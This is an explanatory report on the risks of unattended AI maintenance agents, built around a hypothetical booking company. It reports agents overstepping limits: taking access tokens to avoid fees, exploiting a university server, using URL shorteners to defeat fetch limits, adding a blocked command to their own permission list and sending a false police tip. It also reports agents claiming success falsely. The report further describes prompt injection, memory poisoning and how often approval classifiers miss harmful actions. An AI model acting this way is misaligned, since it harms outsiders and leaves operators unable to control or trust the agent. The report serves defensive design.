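Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so many agents keep notes for later runs. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which the agent can write to a memory file and its program adds the file's contents to the instructions for every new session. If the agent wrongly guesses one night that `export_old` is safe to delete and writes that down, every later run receives the note along with the operator's own rules.

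*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a failure in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. After handling an alert, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in `HEARTBEAT.md`, a filename the system reserved for a checklist. Any text in that file switched on a mode in which the model answered with a fixed code if nothing needed attention, and the program removed the code before sending the message. The user received no replies for 13 hours, though every component was working as designed. Wu concludes that an agent's ordinary file tools should not be able to write to any file with a special meaning for the system.

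It is safest to treat other notes as claims to check. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a loop that measures the system's actual state early in each cycle instead of relying on stored summaries. A useful note would also include its date and the command that established the fact, so a later run can repeat the command.

Restoring a server from a backup doesn't necessarily correct the agent's notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, observes that the system that can be rolled back is usually separate from the one that holds the memory. The booking company's agent could still have a note that it had finished a repair, even though the restoration had undone it.

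### Processes that outlive the task

Agents also leave things running. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week laboratory test of six OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own isolated virtual machine, with email, a chat channel, persistent memory files, an unrestricted shell and, in some cases, administrator rights. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

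OpenClaw runs scheduled tasks and, by default, also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. Both features were faulty during the study, and scheduled tasks often failed to start. People triggered most of the agents' actions but did not approve each command. The team looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often failures occur.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agents tried four times to get them to work endlessly. On the first attempt, an agent watched its files for changes, saw none for about three minutes and stopped. On the second, the researcher asked an agent to keep a timestamp in a file and check that it stayed up to date. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly mentioned wasted resources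 and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

A third attempt confused one agent for about six minutes, until it ended the conversation. In the fourth, the researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. After nine days they were still replying and had used about 60,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). That is a modest amount of text, but one agent had also set up a timed job to check for new messages indefinitely.

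On Linux, an operator can run the agent as a service under systemd, the program that manages services on most distributions. By default, systemd ends every process the service started when the service stops. A new scheduled job would survive this, so a script should compare the server's list of scheduled jobs before and after each run. Hermes withholds its own scheduling tool from scheduled runs by default to prevent runaway loops, but this alone doesn't stop an agent with shell access from scheduling jobs through the operating system.

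An expiry date limits the damage a forgotten job can do. Anthropic makes recurring `/loop` tasks expire after seven days for this reason. Levi (2026), in *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents*, an article on a security company's blog, claims that no scheduler offers an expiry date. This overlooks `/loop`, but the article's remedy is still useful for schedulers that lack one. The operator keeps a separate list with an owner and a review date for each job, and switches a job off if its review date passes or its owner leaves.

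### False success and late discovery

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret, but the agent had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it reset its email program and then reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner found the message still in the online mailbox, and the agent had lost its own access to email. Shapira and colleagues point out that such a report creates a false record of the system, which people and later runs may rely on. In Li's tests, agents reported success in 90 per cent of the trials in which they had duplicated an action.

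A report can also be false because the agent received bad material. In Wu's system, a nightly job was supposed to collect ideas from the user's notes, but a bug filled its input with error messages. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis was fictional.)

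A faulty scheduled job keeps running until someone notices, so the time that takes matters a great deal. Levi observes that people may read a nightly job's output days later, and often skim it because it was right every previous morning. Over eight weeks, Wu collected 22 failures that had raised no usable alarm. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks. A person reading the output found about 70 per cent of them. These figures describe one system, run by one person with an AI assistant that also drafted the paper. They exclude failures that the tests caught at once and failures that nobody has found yet.

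In the longest of these failures, macOS blocked a scheduled backup to an external disk for 60 days. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. An outside check therefore has to distinguish between finding no problem and being unable to look.

For the booking company, an outside check could be a script that runs after the agent under a different account. Besides free disk space, it should measure what the agent might have damaged, for example by counting the customer documents. The script could also compare the number of bookings with the previous day's, confirm that last night's backup exists and make a test booking on the website.

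A second model can look for problems that no script checks for, but it makes mistakes too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), the follow-up to Wu's study, describes an observer that reads the system's output and cannot change anything. In its first week, the observer reported a defect that didn't exist.

### Rising costs and stop conditions

The cost of a scheduled agent is easy to underestimate. *Good to Go* (2026) calculates that a task every 30 minutes makes 1,440 model calls a month, assuming one call per run. An agent that gives five commands and then a final answer needs six calls per run, or 8,640 a month, and the calls get longer as its notes grow. *Good to Go* proposes recording one successful run and replaying its steps without the model. This would suit a fixed task, but a replayed deletion would apply to whatever files were there at the time.

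A spending limit keeps the bill down but can leave the work unfinished. Jin and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget for the whole simulated period, and in some set-ups the money ran out about a quarter of the way through. Reaching a spending or time limit should therefore trigger an alert, and stopping the run doesn't reverse the changes it has already made. Cai warns that if a command is allowed to run longer than the agent that called it, the agent can time out first and leave a misleading alarm. The command should have the shortest time limit, the agent a longer one, and the scheduler the longest.

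After several failures in a row, the safest course is to stop the schedule until a person has investigated. By default, Hermes only suggests, after three consecutive failures, that the operator fix, pause or remove the job, and the timer keeps running. One successful run resets the count, as does a run in which the agent wrongly claims success. The booking company should therefore have its outside check script count failed checks and switch off the timer after a set number. For a sudden fall in the number of bookings or customer documents, one failed check should be enough.

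## How does an agent come to reach more than its operator intended?

The booking company's agent has three tasks, but its ambient authority covers everything its account and credentials allow. While deleting old logs, it could also open the file that contains the database password.

Passwords and tokens extend the agent's reach beyond the machine. To find out how far, the company would have to list everything the agent's account can read, add whatever the credentials in those files open, and search the newly opened places for more credentials until it found no new ones.

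### From a log file to the cloud account

Suppose one night the largest file on the disk is the backup script's log, which has recorded the same error for weeks. Failing jobs are part of the agent's task, so it opens the script to look for the cause. The script reads the company's cloud token from a settings file. Because the script runs under the agent's account, the agent can read that file too. It uses the token to query the hosting provider and learns that the backup storage is full. It then deletes the oldest backups, and the script works again.

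An agent given a task about log files has now deleted backups on another company's machines without breaking into anything. The company running the agent had created the token for a script that only copied files, so even a powerful token did little harm. An agent can use the same token for anything the provider allows. If the company gave the token full rights, the agent could rent more servers or delete this one. It might also be able to reset the server's administrator password and log back in with more rights than it started with.

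Agents that people install on their own machines can generally reach more than their operators intended. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenClaw and similar programs run with the full privileges of the user who launches them. Their components aren't isolated from each other either. The one that writes the agent's notes has the same rights as the one that runs shell commands, so a fault in either puts the user's whole account at risk.

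An agent can sometimes cause an outage using only its own account's rights, without any stray credential. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked for a basic security diagnosis, and the agent went on to change the firewall and stop services until nobody could reach the system. Each step looked reasonable given the one before. No attacker was involved. The request was vague, and the agent's account could change the system as well as inspect it. The paper uses the case as an illustration and doesn't estimate how often such things happen.

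### Credentials and tools left within reach

At PocketOS, the agent lacked a credential it needed, so it used a token that its owner had created for managing web domains. More recent models have behaved similarly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on outside websites in ways nobody had intended. The cases come from tests and internal use, not from customers' servers.

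Two of the cases involved access tokens, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In a test, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to get property map data that a local government provided to the public only for a fee. The map sends visitors' browsers a settings file containing working access tokens. The model took the tokens from that file and queried the map's server directly. In the other case, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives any visitor a token. It used one to query the agency's database without paying.

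Neither token was secret, and a website that gives out working tokens is poorly set up to charge for its data. But the tokens were presumably meant to make the map and the dashboard work, not to give away the data behind them. A server accepts a valid token whatever the purpose of the request, and so would the cloud provider in the booking company's case.

During a test that involved a scientific analysis, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. A careful person would have written to the university or given up, but the model looked for another way to do the calculation. It found a software flaw elsewhere on the site and used it to run commands on the university's server.

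Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. When Hermes blocks a dangerous command in a scheduled job, the agent has to find another way to do the task, and it may find an unguarded one, such as using a token from a nearby file. The operator can reduce this risk by removing the token or by telling the agent to end the run after a block, though the agent may not follow that instruction.

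*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, catalogues 44 cases so far in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope), and found elements of both in 25. Like a collection of press stories, the catalogue can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It also concentrates on deliberate overreach, but the booking company could equally lose its backups to an agent that misunderstood its task.

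Some products now keep credentials where the agent can't read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes this setup in Duet, an Anthropic agent that handles tasks in a user's accounts while the user is away. When the agent makes a request to a connected app, a separate service adds the sign-in token. The agent can't copy the token, but it can still make any request that the service passes on, so the token should have narrow rights.

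### Text that the agent takes for an instruction

The model receives everything the agent reads in the same sequence of text as the operator's instruction. The agent's program can label where each part came from, but the labels don't prevent the model from acting on text that didn't come from the operator. *Prompt injection* happens when the model treats text in a web page, file or message as an instruction from its operator. If someone planted that text, the agent uses its own access rights on that person's behalf. Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*.

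The booking company's agent reads text written by people outside the company every night. A web server's log records text that visitors' browsers send, such as the address of the page they request, so anyone on the internet can add a line to it. Customers write the messages in their bookings and the documents they upload. When the agent looks up an unfamiliar error, it may read a forum post by a stranger.

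Deng and colleagues put an instruction in a web page that an OpenClaw agent would read during an ordinary task. The agent followed the instruction and returned the text it specified instead of what the user had asked for, without the user clicking on anything. This shows that injection can work, but not how much damage an attacker could do, because a model may be more likely to print a harmless string than to run a harmful command.

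Strangers' text can also arrive in *skills*, packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. Deng and colleagues cite an audit in which about 26 per cent of community-made skills had security weaknesses. Most of these may be honest mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues cite a separate count of more than 300 malicious skills in public collections. An agent allowed to install skills to fix a failing job can add software to the server without anyone checking it.

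The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant text that instructs the agent to send them the data. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. The booking company's agent meets all three because it can access customer records, reads logs and has an unrestricted internet connection.

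Fetching a web page is also a form of outside communication, because it sends the page's address to the site's owner, and an address can contain data. Anthropic limits the length of addresses in some of its fetch tools, partly to block injection attacks. According to Search Engine Journal, several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, got around those limits with free URL shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one. No attacker prompted the models, and they seem to have done this just to finish their tasks, but it weakened a defence against attackers.

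Write access makes the problem worse because an agent that reads untrusted text could follow a planted instruction to delete files, and deleting data, unlike stealing it, requires no outside connection. Egress control, which limits the addresses a program can connect to, would make the company's bookings harder to steal but wouldn't protect them from deletion. The company can't keep the agent away from the logs, since checking them is the agent's job, but it could have a script reduce them to counts and known error codes first. That would make it harder for the agent to diagnose unfamiliar faults, and diagnosing them was a main reason for using a model.

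### Agents that change their own settings

An agent's tools, notes and limits (such as a list of permitted commands) are often stored in ordinary files. If the agent's account can write to these files, one mistaken edit can change what every later run can do.

Deng and colleagues note that OpenClaw users can turn off important protections, including the sandbox and the check that a plugin is genuine. On most systems, if a user can change a setting by editing a file, any program running under that user's account can change it too.

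Suppose the booking company restores permission prompts, and its agent's program blocks a command to restart the database. The agent finds the list of permitted commands, adds the restart to it and completes the repair. The morning report correctly lists the job as fixed. But the new permission stays, and on later nights it looks like something the operator chose. Nobody has reviewed it, whereas a person who selects "always allow" has at least looked at one command.

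Such changes accumulate. Even if the agent gave itself a lasting permission on only one night in 50, it would have about seven after a year unless somebody removed them. People tend to correct a permission that is too narrow, because it makes a job fail and someone looks into it, but a permission that is too wide causes no error message until the agent misuses it.

The agent's notes can change its behaviour in the same way. In another demonstration by Deng and colleagues, an attacker planted a false rule in OpenClaw's memory, and in later sessions the agent cited that rule when refusing a harmless request. Needless refusal is a mild failure, but a false rule that permitted a harmful action would last just as long. An operator who finds and removes a malicious web page therefore also needs to check what the agent wrote down after reading it.

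Reviewing the notes may not be enough, because a dangerous note can look like a helpful one. "Deletions in `export_old` approved" might record a real decision by the owner, a wrong guess by the agent or a sentence copied from a stranger's document. The company could keep real approvals in a file that another account owns and that the agent can read but not change, so that the agent's own notes never count as permission.

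### Faults in the program that enforces the limits

Protecting the settings helps only if the agent's program applies them correctly, and these programs have bugs. In a 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues looked for such bugs in source code. They mention several local agents, but their data come only from OpenClaw.

The researchers started with 602 security advisories (public notices of a fault) that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. For 446 of them, they recovered the faulty code as it stood before the repair. They ran two standard scanners on this code, Semgrep and CodeQL, which search source code for dangerous patterns without running it. They also wrote extra rules for faults typical of agents, using the 229 advisories from before April, then tested those rules once on the 217 later ones.

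| Scanner | Later faults found with standard rules | With the added rules |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Semgrep | 21.7 per cent | 66.8 per cent |
| CodeQL | 13.8 per cent | 75.1 per cent |

Zhang and colleagues counted a fault as found if the scanner gave a warning anywhere in a file that the repair had changed. This could overcount, because the warning might concern something else in the same file. The new rules also raise many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues ran them on OpenClaw's code as of June and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were real. A developer would have to read about eight warnings to find one fault, so the rules can give an expert a starting point, but an operator can't use them as a test before installing an agent.

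The types of fault matter more to an operator than the scanners' scores. The largest group, 77 of the 446, were authorization bypasses, in which the program does something for a caller who has no right to request it. Another 31 were path traversals, in which a file name leads outside the directory the program was supposed to stay in. Another 15 involved following a link to a file stored elsewhere, much as a deletion can follow a junction on Windows. Semgrep's standard rules missed all 15. OpenClaw's advisories rated about a third of the faults as high or critical in severity.

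An operator can therefore set every limit correctly and still have an agent that gets past one of them. For example, a sandbox doesn't contain a file operation if the program resolves the file's location outside the sandbox. Installing updates removes the known faults, but an agent that runs unattended for months may go that long without one. The figures don't show how many of the faults anyone exploited, or that OpenClaw is less safe than its rivals, since a popular program attracts more people looking for faults.

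### When the damage falls on outsiders

An agent with open internet access can also affect people who have no dealings with its operator. In the best-documented recent example, during an automated test at Anthropic in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The published accounts don't mention a schedule or a person approving what the model submitted.

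In the test, the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. One of the pages was about an unsolved homicide, on a police website that collects information from the public.

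At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in and submitted the form. It wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page had not described any suspect. It asked the police to make contact if this was relevant, but left the name and contact fields blank.

The police department's website flagged the message as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems without permission. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, ended the automated test and added a further check for future tests. The police say that Anthropic told them on 7 October and met them the next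 day. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notice to 8 October, after a technical review. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes a "rogue AI" that appears to have tried to pass a bogus tip to the authorities. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, Anthropic thinks the model was creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. Anthropic has an interest in the milder explanation, but the tip's vague wording and empty contact fields fit that explanation well. Either way, an investigator who received the message would have had to treat it as coming from a possible witness.

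The instructions listed forbidden actions, so any action missing from the list appeared to be allowed. An operator could easily repeat this mistake. A false witness statement could mislead a murder inquiry, but the ban on submitting "anything destructive" would have covered one only if the model interpreted "destructive" that broadly. It would have been safer to list the few sites where the model could submit forms and have a separate program block submissions to all others.

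A more explicit ban also failed in another evaluation, where Haiku 4.5 was supposed to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. In a third test, an unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. After the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the form on the real site. Like the agent at PocketOS, it was doing test work but could reach the live system.

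Anthropic says that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". It considers them much less severe than the four incidents in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The Pulse of NH also mentions that an OpenAI agent allegedly accessed Hugging Face's systems without authorisation during a cybersecurity test in July. Anthropic's judgement seems fair for the tip, but the tip's low impact was partly luck, because Anthropic had no control over the police spam filter. ITmedia reports that the company has cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work.

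This kind of damage is hard to find, even for a company that keeps full records. For its September assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of model runs for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. In an earlier, narrower search, Anthropic had missed one of the four break-ins. The larger scan found no other case as serious as those four. But the false tip was a polite message on a public form, which doesn't resemble a break-in, and Anthropic didn't discover it until almost three weeks after publishing the assessment.

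The booking company has less evidence, because its outside check only counts bookings and customer documents on its own server. The check would pass even on a night when the agent had sent a false message to a stranger. To discover the message, someone would have to read the agent's transcript or keep a separate record of what it sent to other sites. Otherwise the company would probably first hear of it from the person who received it.

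## Would a person approving each step prevent the damage?

The booking company could turn permission prompts back on, so that its agent runs a command only after an employee has read and approved it. This would stop mistakes that a person can recognize from the prompt, as long as someone is awake to read it.

### What a person may know that the agent doesn't

Much of what makes a command dangerous isn't recorded on the server. The employee who mounted the customer uploads inside `export_old` may remember doing it and refuse to let the agent delete the folder. A colleague who was raising prices when the disk filled up would know that half the cottages' prices have already gone up.

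A person can also refuse a command because it doesn't fit the task. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume contained the word `volumeDelete`, and a developer who saw that in an approval prompt might well have asked why fixing a credential in the test environment required deleting a volume.

The pause is short compared with the time lost to an accident. Suppose checking a command takes two minutes, and a destructive command would lose the company 100 hours of work. If the employee catches every destructive command, the checks save more time than they take as long as more than one command in 3,000 is destructive.

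### How people answer prompts in practice

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

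An experiment described in the same announcement gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is known as *approval fatigue*.

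The testers were not protecting projects of their own, so an employee guarding her own company's bookings would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product that replaces the prompts. But even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five dangerous commands in six. If the booking company's employee caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, her two-minute checks would save more money than they cost only if more than about one prompt in 400 was dangerous.

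Many approval prompts also leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the program approve actions automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the user approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

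Sometimes even a full description of a command isn't enough for a reviewer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may be somewhere else. When two of the booking company's runs overlapped, the second deleted an archive that looked like the remains of a failed job. A reviewer could have recognized the danger only by knowing that the first run was still writing to the archive.

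### Approving commands in advance

If an agent needs approval to clear a full disk at 02:00, the disk stays full until an employee arrives at 08:00. The command may also be out of date by then, because the folder the agent proposed to empty may hold different files.

Operators of unattended jobs approve commands in advance, often by choosing "always allow" during a trial run. This approval covers more than the command they see on the screen. Suppose the prompt shows `find /srv/site/logs -mtime +30 -delete`, which deletes logs more than 30 days old. Approving exactly that command lets the agent delete any file of that age in the folder every night, including invoices that somebody stores there next year. Approving any command that begins with `find /srv/site` would also let the agent delete the customer uploads. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can allow a destructive option that the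 person who wrote it didn't anticipate.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, in which Michael and Roesner found that a permission set in advance may not fit the later situation.

Even people who sit at the keyboard often give the model broad permissions. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, for example by allowing any command that begins with `python`, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

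A command isn't necessarily safe to allow permanently just because somebody has approved it many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Users of Anthropic's desktop tasks can at least review and revoke saved approvals on the task's page.

A stricter arrangement is Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*. It permits certain harmless actions, such as reading files in the project, and refuses any other action that the operator's rules don't allow, so the run never waits for a person to answer. On the booking company's server, this would stop many unexpected deletions, but also most repairs of unfamiliar faults.

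### Asking only before irreversible actions

An operator can also require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, which would make prompts rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8 per cent of 998,481 sampled actions appeared irreversible. If the booking company's agent took 20 actions a night and the same share were irreversible, it would ask for approval about once every six nights. A maintenance agent probably deletes more than the average agent, though. Claude also had to estimate the 0.8 per cent figure by classifying single actions without seeing the rest of the run, and it could not always tell real work from tests.

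People may review requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical reviewers of the same agent, one asked five times and the other hundreds of times. The second is more likely to approve a harmful action out of habit, despite nominally providing more oversight. Claude Code users also reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. But users often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so this doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous deletion.

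The program still has to recognize which actions are irreversible. Claude Code's "ask" rules require approval when a command matches certain text, and Anthropic notes that a rule for `git push` misses the same operation written as `git -C <dir> push`. A rule for the deletion command `rm` would miss `find` with the `-delete` option and a web request that deletes a volume. When a simple match isn't enough, Anthropic suggests using a separate script to inspect the full command.

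On the booking company's server, a good set of rules would catch the deletion of `export_old` and the cloud backups. It would probably miss the second run of the price script, because prices look easy to change back. Customers might already have booked at the wrong price by the time someone corrected it.

### Reviewing proposed changes the next morning

If the agent only proposes changes at night, a person can review them during the day. Anthropic's cloud tasks support this for code by having the agent, by default, put its changes on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code that a person can examine before merging it into the main one. Reviewing commands after the agent has run them may reveal a deletion but can't prevent it.

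The booking company's agent could write a repair script and leave it for an employee to run at 08:00. She could notice that the script deletes `export_old`, or that it raises prices a second time. But if the disk was full, the website would stay down overnight. She would also have to check that the server hadn't changed since the agent wrote the script. Her review wouldn't cover what the agent did while investigating, such as sending data to an outside website.

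Morning review also depends on how many proposals people have to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

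Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

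Thinner review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, although He and colleagues note that this measure misses hidden defects and outages. They studied one unusually AI-friendly company, where reviewers were reading code, not commands for a live server. One proposal a night is a light load by comparison, but the booking company needs someone who can read a shell script, and the load would grow with each agent it added.

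### Letting a second model judge each action

Auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of a person, needs nobody awake. Most actions that only read data, along with file edits inside the project, skip the classifier. For everything else, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested the design on three sets of actions:

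| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

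The second stage makes the tool far less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent miss rate matters most for a maintenance agent, but it comes from only about nine misses in 52 actions. Even if those actions are typical, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history. The booking company's instruction to "free disk space" could easily lead to the same error.

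In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier did much better than people, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Requiring approval from these testers as well would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943. The commands in this experiment were clearly dangerous, however, whereas the 52 real actions were attempts to solve a user's problem and were harder to judge.

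Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and "serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Users chose their own modes and tasks, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work. Both figures cover only flagged sessions, so neither is a failure rate for all sessions.

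Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the classifier receives, so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision. It generally removes the output of the agent's commands too, so that text planted in a file can't influence it either. On the booking company's server, the classifier would probably block the deletion of `export_old`, because its default rules cover the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Those rules could also block the deletion of old logs, so the company would have to write an exception. If the exception covered old exports too, the classifier could allow the deletion, because without command output it wouldn't have a listing showing that the customer uploads were mounted inside. It might also allow the second run of the price script, since the company had asked the agent to fix failing jobs.

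In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. According to Anthropic's engineering account, a run without a user interface ends at that point. The current manual, though, says that a run with no way to ask a person refuses the action and keeps working, so the agent can look for another route. If it tried four dangerous routes, each with an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would get through about 53 per cent of the time. A script that ended the run after the third block would lower that only to about 43 per cent, while one that ended it after the first block would keep it at 17 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier may reject similar commands for the same reason.

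### Watching the whole run

In some harmful runs, each step looks acceptable on its own. If the agent reads the backup script's settings, uses the token it finds there and then deletes old backups, only the last step is destructive, and it could look like routine cleanup. A monitor that follows the whole run could recognize the pattern and stop the agent after it takes the token.

Experienced Claude Code users seem to supervise in a similar way. Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to around 9 per cent, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the same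 figures show that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but even experienced users let more than nine turns in ten run to the end. Anthropic's study doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

Nobody at the booking company can interrupt a run at 02:00, so a program would have to do it. The program could stop the agent after it deletes a certain number of files, or when it reads a credential and then contacts an outside address. It would have to check each action before it takes effect, because PocketOS lost its volume to a single request. It would also have to monitor sessions together, because each of the overlapping runs looked reasonable alone. Such rules are much harder to write before an accident than after one.

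### Should irreversible changes wait for a person?

People who want human approval before every irreversible production change can cite Anthropic's own advice. Anthropic promotes auto mode as safer than the way most users answer prompts, but still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The best argument for human review is that the fact that determines whether a change is safe often isn't recorded on the server. A classifier can't take account of a mount that nobody documented or a half-finished price change that somebody mentioned only in conversation. Irreversible changes should also be rare enough for a reviewer to read each one properly. The low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment comes from people who answered many prompts in a row about work that wasn't theirs. The experiment didn't test well-informed owners who get one question a week.

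The opposing view is that enforced limits and automatic checks prevent damage better than human approval does. ServiceNow takes this position when it compares an engineering control to a wall, and Railway's Abdelwahab also trusts guardrails. Anthropic makes part of the case, arguing that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The best argument for limits is that they work equally well at 02:00 and after the fiftieth prompt. They also don't depend on anyone recognizing the danger, so they hold even when the agent, the classifier and the employee all misread the same command.

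A careful reviewer would also want limits, so the two sides disagree more about the actions those limits must still allow. On the booking company's server, for example, the disk might fill up at night and only a deletion would free space. Waiting for an employee means losing bookings until morning, as happened twice last winter. Letting the model delete files without approval risks losing a season's customer documents, because the classifier missed about one overreaching action in six. Waiting is better for a small company that can survive two bad nights a year, but a business that loses far more from each hour offline could reasonably let the model act.

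## What permissions should the agent hold?

Enforced limits work without anyone watching, but someone has to decide beforehand what they should allow. The usual starting point is *least privilege*, which means giving a process only the permissions its task requires. The booking company instead ran its agent under an existing account, giving it access to everything that account could reach.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, calls this problem *excessive agency*. According to its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a model's mistaken or manipulated output can do damage because the model has too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The booking company's agent has all three. Its shell can run any program on the server, its database password can delete any booking, and nothing outside the model checks a deletion before it happens.

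This definition applies regardless of why the output was wrong. An operator can rarely predict what will mislead the agent, but can work out in advance everything the agent's account would let it do.

### Work that doesn't need a model

An agent needs fewer permissions if scripts do part of its work. On Linux, the standard tool `logrotate` compresses old logs and deletes them after a set period. It follows a fixed rule, so no text in a log can lead it to delete something else.

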